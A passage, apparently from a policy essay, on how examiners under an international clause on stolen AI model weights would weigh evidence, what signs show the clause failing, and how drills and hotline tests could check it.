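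The examiners would then judge only the strength of the evidence, and they can measure part of that. Developers' ordinary records show how often decoys are opened and large transfers go unexplained when nobody has stolen anything. Security testers can stage authorised thefts to find out how often a real theft leaves the same signs. For the part that can't be measured, each examiner could write down an estimate before hearing the others, and the clause could use the median. One partisan examiner out of five could then shift the median only as far as a neighbouring estimate.

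### Signs that a clause is failing

Some failures would be visible before a major theft exposed them:

- **Outsiders hear first.** If journalists or security companies keep revealing intrusions that custodians never reported, the clause is giving custodians too little reason to come forward.
- **Nearly every alert is real.** With a threshold of 10 percent, many alerts should turn out to be false. If few do, examiners are probably waiting for stronger evidence than the clause requires.
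- **Governments answer alerts late, or not at all.** There may have been too many false alarms, or the alerts may contain too little for anyone to act on.
- **Findings stop just short of the standard.** A run of cases at 85 percent would suggest that the panel is avoiding the consequences of reaching 90.
- **Panel members vote with their governments.** Honest experts will sometimes disagree, but not always along the lines of their countries' alliances.
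- **The register shrinks.** Developers may be splitting models up, or delaying registration, to stay outside the clause.
- **Emergency measures never end.** Repeated renewals without new evidence would mean that the expiry date has no effect.
- **Governments act before the examiners report.** The clause may be too slow for the decisions it is supposed to guide.

A year without a trigger does not show that a clause works. The parties could learn more from unannounced drills, in which testers copy a harmless file disguised as weights out of a developer's network and record how many days pass before each step. The channel also needs testing. During the Cold War, operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour.
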